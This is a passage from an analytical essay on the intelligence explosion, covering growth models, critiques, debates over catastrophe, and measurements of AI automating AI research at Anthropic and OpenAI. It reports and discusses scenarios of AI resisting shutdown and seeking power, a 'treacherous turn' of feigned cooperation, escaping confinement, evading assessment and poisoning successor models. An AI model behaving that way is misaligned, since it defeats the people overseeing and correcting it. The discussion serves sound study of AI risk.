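Chemical reactions and chip manufacturing are harder to speed up than software, so fixed delays should slow a hardware-driven explosion more than a software-driven one. Ord's examples show that growth could still be very fast even with a fixed minimum delay.

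### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that machines' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. This is a stronger claim than that an intelligence explosion will compress years of progress into months. A burst of progress that raised AI far above its present level and then faded could be an intelligence explosion in that weaker sense, even though it would not fit the singularity hypothesis.

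Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion, since extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In one model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such curves with a 1960 model that implied the world's population would be infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Nothing observed in 2025 or 2026 meets his burden of proof, because a few years of rapid progress cannot show that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. The claim that there could be a shorter burst has become less extraordinary, however, now that AI does so much of the work of building AI.

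Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. *From AGI to ASI* replies that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. It estimates that hardware, investment and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, enough to run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. At that rate, AI could offset the growing difficulty for a while. Whether it could continue to do so depends on r, which remains uncertain.

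The third reason, bottlenecks, has held up best. Researchers have found plausible ways around each bottleneck described above, but they have not shown that any of these workarounds would last through a long acceleration.

Physical limits are a fourth factor that could slow the acceleration. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and that many forecasters expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end this decade. These limits have not yet stopped growth in computing, partly because companies keep buying more chips. They also constrain software progress less. By one measure, better algorithms alone cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

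Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Recent data confirm the pattern, with every tenfold increase in training computing adding about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a linear gain in points could still sustain an explosion if each point multiplied research productivity by enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate their threshold of 15 per cent a point by treating better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power and assuming that the returns to research are 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency then adds about 15 points and has to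 make research about ten times as productive, which requires roughly 15 per cent a point. They estimate that each point adds only 9 per cent, which would make research less than four times as productive.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 9 per cent comes from Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. To calculate the threshold, they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one 2026 estimate is tenfold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent figure already exceeds. The threshold would be higher if research effort has been growing faster than they assume. This is quite possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.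 "Not yet, but getting closer" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the margin is too small to support much confidence in it.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, and used Turing as the example. Thorstad replied that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A measurement from 2026 also comes from a single moment, so even a result above the threshold could not show how long the acceleration would last.

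### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a single project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, in which "foom" means a sudden takeoff.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right ideas years early and deliberately used his tools to build better tools, yet he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands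 of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

Hanson also thought that each great innovation gave its first adopters less of an advantage than the one before. Early humans displaced nearly all their rivals. The groups who brought farming to Europe supplied only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because the locals learned to farm too. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, but much of the benefit went to its neighbours. Hanson expected AI to follow the trend, with gains spreading through trade and copying.

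Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team improves a tool by 50 per cent and that tool accounts for 5 per cent of its performance, the team gains only 2.5 per cent. If the tool accounts for half of its performance, the gain is 25 per cent, which might be enough to find the next improvement. A mouse helps with typing but not with thinking, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving what matters most. Yudkowsky also expected the gains to stay where they arose, because AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned.

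AI has not developed quite as either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. Hanson thought that computer emulations of human brains would probably come before hand-built AI, but general-purpose language models came first. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said it would count somewhat against his view if they did. Progress in recent years has been fast but fairly steady. The leading models also share a basic design, a large neural network called a transformer, so ideas move between companies more easily than Yudkowsky expected.

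Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much of a project's progress comes from inside it, which depends on what limits that progress. A company whose AI did all the research, using chips the company already owned, would be close to Yudkowsky's picture. If the company constantly needed new chips, power stations and data from elsewhere, it would have to share the gains with its suppliers, as Hanson expected.

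### Signs in the wider economy

If AI were already setting off explosive growth across the economy, national statistics should show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of such growth. If computers and software can readily replace other inputs, for example, productivity growth should speed up and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. He concluded from his tests that the singularity was not near, though his data predate the present generation of AI.

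More recent figures also show little economic effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to GDP as still small relative to its measured capabilities. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

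These numbers are good evidence that no economy-wide explosion is under way. They are much weaker evidence against a software-driven one, because AI research is a tiny part of the economy and its efficiency can grow at an accelerating rate for some time before output responds. Output would be a more useful warning sign if Hanson was right that the gains spread through trade from the start.

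## Arguments that the outcome would be good or catastrophic

The growth models describe how fast machines would improve if AI research got past the limits on computing power, data and human labour, but not what the machines would do, or for whom. People who agree about the speed can therefore disagree completely about the result. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a 1998 meeting with Ray Kurzweil, who was looking forward to intelligent machines and convinced him that they might be near.

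### Good's condition

Good predicted that people would never need another invention, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the extract that Gizmodo published, Barrat complains that people who quote the prediction nearly always leave out the condition. Good had been blunter in a 1959 report, quoted in Stafforini's online collection of quotations. He wrote that whether the explosion led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

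The condition is harder to meet than it sounds because a machine that nobody yet controls has to explain how to control it, and the explanation is only as trustworthy as the machine. People would need an independent way to check the explanation, or a prior reason to believe the machine is honest. Researchers now call the underlying problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

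Vinge thought the condition would fail. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also disagreed with the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, in contact only with masters who thought a million times more slowly. For every minute the masters experienced, the prisoners would have nearly two years to think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

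The story of the house assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which is the point in dispute. It does suggest that confinement would not hold a fast-thinking machine that wanted to get out. The argument about rules concerns people's behaviour and resembles the fear of international competition in Good's 1998 note, which ends with the thought that "we are lemmings" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2023).

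### Decades of medical progress in a few years

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the most detailed case for the benefits. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biologist, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument about medicine has four steps:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
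2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than a shortage of time or money does. The same people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.
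4. Millions of artificial geniuses could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a year, because cells take days to grow and some experiments have to be done in sequence. He expects drug trials to be less of an obstacle than they are now. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a few extra months of life. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because their effect was so large.

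The second step is the weakest. A discovery that everyone missed for 25 years looks easy only in hindsight, and a laboratory with ten times as many good ideas might just have a longer queue for its equipment. Amodei calls his figures guesses. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a tenfold increase, because even doubling the pace of medical progress would save many lives.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the best human level for five to ten years. The critic sees no reason why it should stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that extra intelligence helps less and less once other things limit progress. This is a good answer about cures, which have to wait for experiments, but a poorer one about danger, since deceiving an official or breaking into a computer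 network does not require years of laboratory work.

### Whether people could absorb the change

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argues that even very fast progress would feel manageable. He thinks the takeoff has already begun and has been "much less weird" than people expected, with each marvel soon becoming routine. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that the world will get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He expects people to find new things to do, partly because they care far more about other people than about machines, and says that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs.

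He also argues for calm on mathematical grounds, because exponential growth always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". This argument holds when the growth rate is constant. Each year then brings the same proportional change, so people who coped last year have some reason to expect to cope next year. In an intelligence explosion, however, the growth rate rises, and a smooth curve can go from doubling in a year to doubling in a month. People's success in adjusting to past growth is poor evidence that they could adjust to a pace nobody has experienced.

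Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), doubts that AI will affect jobs the way earlier technologies did. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices because they had other abilities that employers needed. AI is improving across most intellectual abilities at once, so it could also learn the new jobs that replace the old ones. He expects slow adoption by businesses to delay these effects, though by less than many people think.

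Kurzweil is optimistic instead because he expects people to merge with AI, which would leave no separate superintelligence for them to fear. As Fortune (2026) summarises his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, AI would reach human level around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merged around 2045. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps those dates and describes connecting the brain to computers in the cloud.

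By Kurzweil's dates, about 16 years would pass between human-level AI and the merger of humans with machines. Machines that improved quickly in that time could be far ahead of humans before anyone merged with them. A merger would protect people only if brain technology, which depends on surgery and slow biological research, keeps up with software.

Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be clearly safer than building separate machines, but he concluded that it was not. One of his reviewers pointed out that the first enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Humans have competitive instincts from millions of years of evolution, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder. Vinge still thought the best future he could ask for was one in which people became their own successors. But he wondered what a mind that had grown for thousands of years would have in common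 with the person it started as. That person could no longer exist in the ordinary sense, even if they had survived in Kurzweil's sense.

### Good by default or good with effort

Optimists differ over how much work a good outcome needs. The title of Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* expresses the view that it needs little. Altman can seem to agree. In a July 2026 interview, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, he called the singularity "hugely positive". Riemer and Peter (2026) quote and dispute this in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Yet in Altman's essay, the good future depends on solving alignment first and then spreading access to superintelligence widely. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the essay's soothing tone hides how demanding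 those two tasks are, and that "the default is for everything to be not fine".

The first of Amodei's two essays describes a world in which "everything goes right", and the second goes through what could go wrong. He asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing as a new country. A national security adviser would worry about the country's intentions, about terrorists or dictators using it, and about the upheaval it would cause even if it were peaceful. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". He also complains about "doomerism", by which he means treating catastrophe as inevitable or thinking about it quasi-religiously. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls this a false balance that makes Amodei look moderate compared with people whose arguments he should answer.

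Conditional optimists, who expect success only with great effort, may put the chance of disaster as high as campaigners against the technology do. The two groups disagree about whether the effort will happen and whether it could work. On policy, conditional optimists differ more from people who expect a good outcome by default, because only those who expect it by default can treat precautions as mere delay.

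### Why intelligence might not bring good aims

One argument for expecting a good outcome by default is that very intelligent beings would understand morality and act on it. Nick Bostrom disputes this with his "orthogonality thesis", which he set out in 2012 and developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine might know everything people have written about kindness and use it only to predict their behavior.

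Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reason leads an agent to act morally. On a view associated with David Hume, reason helps an agent get what it wants but cannot determine what it wants. On a view associated with Immanuel Kant, a fully rational being would recognise moral duties as binding. If Kant's followers are right, greater intelligence might bring better conduct. But relying on that would be rash, partly because a machine could be superb at designing weapons or software without being fully rational in Kant's sense.

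The thesis is about what is possible, so it removes a guarantee without showing which goals are likely. Developers train models on human writing and then reward behaviour they like, rather than picking goals at random from everything conceivable.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to close the gap between possible and likely. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and seize resources, none of which anybody had asked for. Bostrom made a similar argument and called it "instrumental convergence". Its steps are:

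1. A capable AI system pursues some goal over a long period.
2. For most goals, more money, computing power and influence make success more likely. A shutdown or a change of goal makes it less likely.
3. The system therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, almost whatever its goal is.
4. People control the resources and the off switch, so they are in the way.

On Omohundro's argument, a system could endanger people without hating them. The danger is greatest when its goal has no natural end and leaves out people's interests. A system whose goal was to finish one small task, or to have its overseers' approval at every step, would have much less to gain from power. The argument therefore depends on what sort of goals training produces, as well as on how many goals power would help achieve.

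Amodei restates the argument in terms of training. Developers reward a model for succeeding at thousands of different tasks, and gaining control of the situation helps in many of them. The model might learn that power is generally useful and apply that lesson in the real world. Amodei replies that predictions from first principles about how a model will generalise have often been wrong, and that people who do not build these systems underestimate how often a neat theory turns out to be false. He also argues that models don't seem to pursue a single goal relentlessly. They learn a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they are trained on, and later training appears mostly to select among those characters.

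But Amodei finds another version of the worry more convincing because it does not depend on power-seeking. He argues that training sometimes produces strange behaviour, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and purposeful, and that some of that will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that people deserve to die for how they treat animals or that it is in a video game it has to win. He compares this with human upbringing, which usually works but occasionally produces someone who does terrible harm.

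His replies weaken the claim that disaster is certain more than the claim that it is a serious risk. The evidence about humanlike characters comes from present models, whose abilities are limited. Developers are also training models on longer tasks with more independence, which makes the first step of Omohundro's argument increasingly true. Neither argument can establish whether the humanlike character or the pressure to succeed would dominate in a much stronger system.

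### Yudkowsky and Soares, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the most uncompromising case for catastrophe. He co-founded an organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a sentence quoted by Lawfare, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

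Yudkowsky and Soares begin from the claim that machines will not stop at the human level. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong post about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one contributor supports this claim with chess and Go, in which programs passed the best players and kept improving. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they do not write its goals and cannot read them from those numbers. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving children but produced people who like sweet food and use contraception. Training for helpfulness might likewise produce a system whose goals are only loosely connected with helping. They argue that, given the pressure towards gaining power, such a system would take the world's resources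 for its own purposes and people would die as a side effect.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects the claim that developers are growing agents. It argues that a language model makes predictions, while the parts of an AI agent that set goals and plan are ordinary software that people wrote and can read. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that prediction and purposeful action overlap, since predicting the physical world well can require running experiments. The article replies that a weather model that cannot run experiments is just less accurate. The argument that planning happens in readable software was stronger when people wrote most of that software. Developers now reward the model itself for completing long tasks, so much of the planning happens inside the model rather than in code that people wrote.

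Critics of the analogy with evolution point to animal breeding. Unlike evolution, breeders have traits in mind, check for them and reject animals that lack them. In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people bred for friendliness would quite plausibly be friendly, at least up to roughly present human abilities. He expected the process to fail eventually, perhaps at a level far beyond ours. Breeding seems the closer comparison, because developers also inspect and correct their models. But breeders can select only for what they observe, and an AI, unlike a dog, might work out that it is being assessed and behave accordingly.

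The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees that an AI smarter than any person who ever lived, with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to flourish, would be "game over". It faults the book under review for leaving several earlier assumptions undefended. Much of the disagreement is about those assumptions, in particular whether such a system would lack any concern for people and whether developers would notice in time.

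Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation would count against the book, which they describe as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They say that a model's misbehaviour would be taken to confirm the danger, while good behaviour could be dismissed as pretence. They run Mechanize, a company that works towards automating jobs. Their complaint is fair against anyone who accepts only the confirming evidence. But a theory about systems far stronger than today's may be hard to test beforehand and still be true, so the complaint does not show that the danger is unreal.

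In a footnote quoted by Mindplex, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, will one day "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They want an international halt for now because they think nobody yet knows how to reach that future. Amodei considers a halt unenforceable. He argues that if some companies stopped, others would continue, and if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would go on.

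### Whether people would get a second try

Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. For this to work with AI, the failures must be visible and survivable, the lessons must still apply to the next system, and there must be time to use them. Altman and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether those conditions would last. Altman expects plenty of mistakes, some of them serious, and trusts society to learn from them quickly.

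Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at some point an AI system will become strong enough to defeat any attempt to correct it. Everything people had learned before then would have come from weaker systems, and if their methods failed on the stronger one, nobody would be left to repair them. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot recall once launched. Bostrom adds that good behaviour might be misleading, because a system that understood its position would cooperate while it was weak and act on its real goals only once it could win. He called this a "treacherous turn".

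How serious this is depends on how quickly AI improves. A participant in the debate over *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that the case for certain doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a radical discontinuity. If progress is more gradual, researchers will study many systems of intermediate strength and have better tools than today's by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. The participant finds the book's case "maybe plausible" without a sudden jump, but cannot see how doom would be certain. That seems right, since gradual progress makes lessons from weaker systems more likely to apply to stronger ones, though even a small step may put a system beyond correction.

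An intelligence explosion would make gradual changes more like sudden ones. If progress were ten times faster than today, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, a safety team that took six months to find and fix a fault would fall behind by what is now five years of progress.

AI could also do the safety research, as Chan and colleagues point out. If work on control sped up as much as work on capability, the overall pace would matter less. But somebody has to judge whether the AI's safety research is sound, which brings back the circularity in Good's condition. The case for delegating this research is strongest where people can check an answer more easily than they could find it, as with a bug in a program or a flaw in a proof, and weakest for broad judgements about whether a successor AI is trustworthy.

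The loop could also pass on faults. A misaligned system that helped to build its successor might corrupt the successor's development, or "poison" it, as Chan and colleagues put it. It could do this without planning to, for example through a subtle bias in how it selected training data. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of inheriting its aims intact, failures were independent, and nobody repaired them, there would be an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure over 20 generations. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would be 2 per cent. A level of reliability that seems excellent for a single model may therefore be inadequate for a rapid series of them.

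Repairs would change those numbers a great deal, and researchers can keep older models to check newer ones. But Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to understand them. Amodei doubts that a variety of AI systems could keep one another in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways and the same flaw might appear in all of them.

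Amodei's hope depends on developers training models to have a stable, decent character and then looking inside them for signs of deception, which could reveal problems before they show in the models' behaviour. If such inspection worked on very capable systems, it would answer a large part of Bostrom's worry, because developers would no longer have to infer a system's aims from its behaviour. Inspection today is partial, and Amodei recommends it as one safeguard among several.

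### Dangers that spread faster than protections

An AI that obeyed every instruction could still help someone commit mass murder, a concern Bill Joy raised in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and large facilities, but the technologies of the new century, Joy wrote in a passage that Amodei quotes, would be "widely within reach of individuals or small groups". Joy concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

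Amodei argues that few people have both the ability and the desire to kill on a large scale. Someone able to make a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a disciplined temperament, and seldom wants to kill strangers. Exceptions such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, have been rare. AI that could guide an untrained person through each step would give the ability to people who do want to kill. If only one person in a hundred million both wanted to cause a plague and had the patience to do it, that would still be about 80 people worldwide.

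Amodei thinks the best objection is that most violent people would not bother with a biological attack, which takes months, may infect the attacker and can't easily target a particular victim. He thinks this lowers the risk but is too weak to rely on, because a determined terrorist group might be patient and a single success could kill millions.

AI would help defenders as well as attackers, but not equally. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and injected into each person. Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, where both are largely software and could move at AI speed. The order of discoveries also matters. If models learn to design pathogens before anyone has built adequate safeguards, defences may catch up too late to help.

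Some protections do not depend on faster AI. Governments could now require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. In a study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The asymmetry between viruses and vaccines is therefore a strong argument for preparation but only a moderate argument for expecting catastrophe.

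### Who would control the machines

A machine might meet Good's condition of docility but obey only its owner. Solving alignment would make such a machine more useful to a tyrant. This danger exists whether or not the arguments about machines' own goals are correct.

Amodei points out that dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that obstacle. He also worries about democracies, where governments have to pay attention to citizens partly because the economy needs their work. If AI did most of that work, citizens would lose this leverage. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse AI to gain or keep power, then democratic governments, and also AI companies, including his own.

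An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company or country three months ahead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack before that happened.

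One reason for doubt is that a country with nuclear weapons could threaten retaliation against even a far more intelligent opponent. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, though he is unsure whether either is feasible. Powerful AI might also gain control through propaganda and surveillance, without any single act that would justify a nuclear response.

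A second check is that no leader would stay far ahead for long if ideas leaked and competitors copied them quickly, as Hanson expected. But a balance between great powers would not necessarily protect the people they govern. Amodei imagines a world divided into rival blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where each government can repress its own population because ordinary citizens have no comparable AI.

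The proposed remedies conflict. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Wide access would make it harder for one group to take over, but it would also give better tools to the extreme individuals Joy warned about, such as terrorists. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei favours a coalition of democracies that secures the lead in AI and shares the benefits with countries that join. A coalition that raced to stay ahead would have less time to make its systems safe. Amodei acknowledges this conflict and hopes that denying advanced chips to authoritarian states would give democracies a few years to work more carefully.

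One possible middle course would combine broad access for ordinary uses, tight limits on uses in biology, and outside supervision of the companies that own the most capable models. Its success would depend on institutions, which arguments about machine intelligence hardly cover.

### How far argument can go

Reasoning alone is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee a good outcome. A machine could understand people without caring about them, and one that cared only about its owner could be bad for everyone else. But reasoning has not shown that catastrophe is inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that training instils the wrong aims, developers miss the fault, the system seeks power and its attempt succeeds. If each of these four steps had a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four would be 66 per cent, which is alarming but well short of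 the certainty in their title.

The same arithmetic also counts against optimism. Someone who gives rebellion by AI, mass murder by terrorists, a seizure of power and a war between rivals a 10 per cent probability each, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of at least one at 34 per cent. Expecting a good outcome means being right about every serious danger, just as predicting catastrophe from AI's own aims means being right about every step in a particular story. Both calculations use invented inputs, and the events are probably connected, so neither is a forecast. They show how much the answer depends on probabilities that reasoning alone cannot supply.

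Researchers can gather evidence on some of those numbers by examining what aims training produces in existing models, how often developers catch faults before release, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. It is much harder to find out whether a method of control that works on weaker systems would also work on one able to defeat it. Experiments with intermediate systems can reduce the uncertainty, but a direct test would require building the system whose safety is in question.

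## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Researchers can already measure how much AI contributes to AI research. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research staff estimate that their own output has grown about fourfold, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be roughly right, because useful work increases less than the amount of code, and the speed of progress increases less than either.

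### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic calculates this figure by dividing the lines it can trace to Claude by all the lines that go into its production code. The figure is probably a little low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the total includes files generated by other software. Company leaders who put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more also count scripts and experimental code.

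Counting lines of code leaves out the decisions behind them. If an engineer works out what a program should do, describes it in a paragraph and has Claude write all 500 lines, Claude's share is 100 per cent. Another Anthropic figure, which Chan and colleagues cite, is closer to the input the growth models require. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work in March 2026 and 26 per cent by August. The level depends on what counts as high-level supervision, so the rise is more informative. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with work that people still direct closely.

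OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, using a method explained in its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier goes through the agents' sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome. In a November 2026 follow-up with the same main title, it estimated that agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

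Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time on inference code, the software that runs finished models. Agents also needed more help with longer tasks. In the September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

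Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, which makes the trend in success rates hard to interpret. The rate will understate improvement if researchers assign harder work as agents get better, and it will rise without any improvement if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This figure measures effort rather than results, since an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing a serious bug.

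Anthropic also uses Claude to judge Claude's own coding sessions. In May 2026, Claude judged that 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended problems had succeeded without correction, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, rather than the usual two to three days. An AI judge may overlook the same mistakes as the AI it is judging, so these percentages are less certain than examples that an engineer has confirmed.

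### Whether more output means more research

The extra work that AI makes possible is often worth less than the work people would have done anyway. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have had someone spend four years on them, so it did not gain four years of research.

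In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning how much the work is worth to the worker, the team or its leaders. Someone who uses AI for dozens of quick jobs that were never worth doing can report a large gain in speed but little gain in value.

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 employees in March 2026. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, compared with having no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

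Outsiders were more critical. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* to say how large its leaders believe the gain is, and suggests that someone independent run the survey. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results were weak evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

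METR had reason to distrust such answers. In the first half of 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still estimated that it had saved them 20 per cent.

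The slowdown is a poor guide to AI research today, because the developers used tools from early 2025 and were doing other work. Their error is still relevant, because they believed the tools had sped them up even though they had no product to sell.

METR's follow-up trial suggested a modest speed-up, but the result was less reliable because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR (2026) therefore considers the new estimate a likely lower bound, though its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Random assignment is the best way to find out whether AI causes a gain, but it requires people willing to work without AI, who become harder to find and less representative as AI improves.

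### Clear goals and research judgement

Benchmarks avoid this problem because the AI works alone. METR gives models many tasks that people have also done, and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours, near the most that METR could measure without new tasks.

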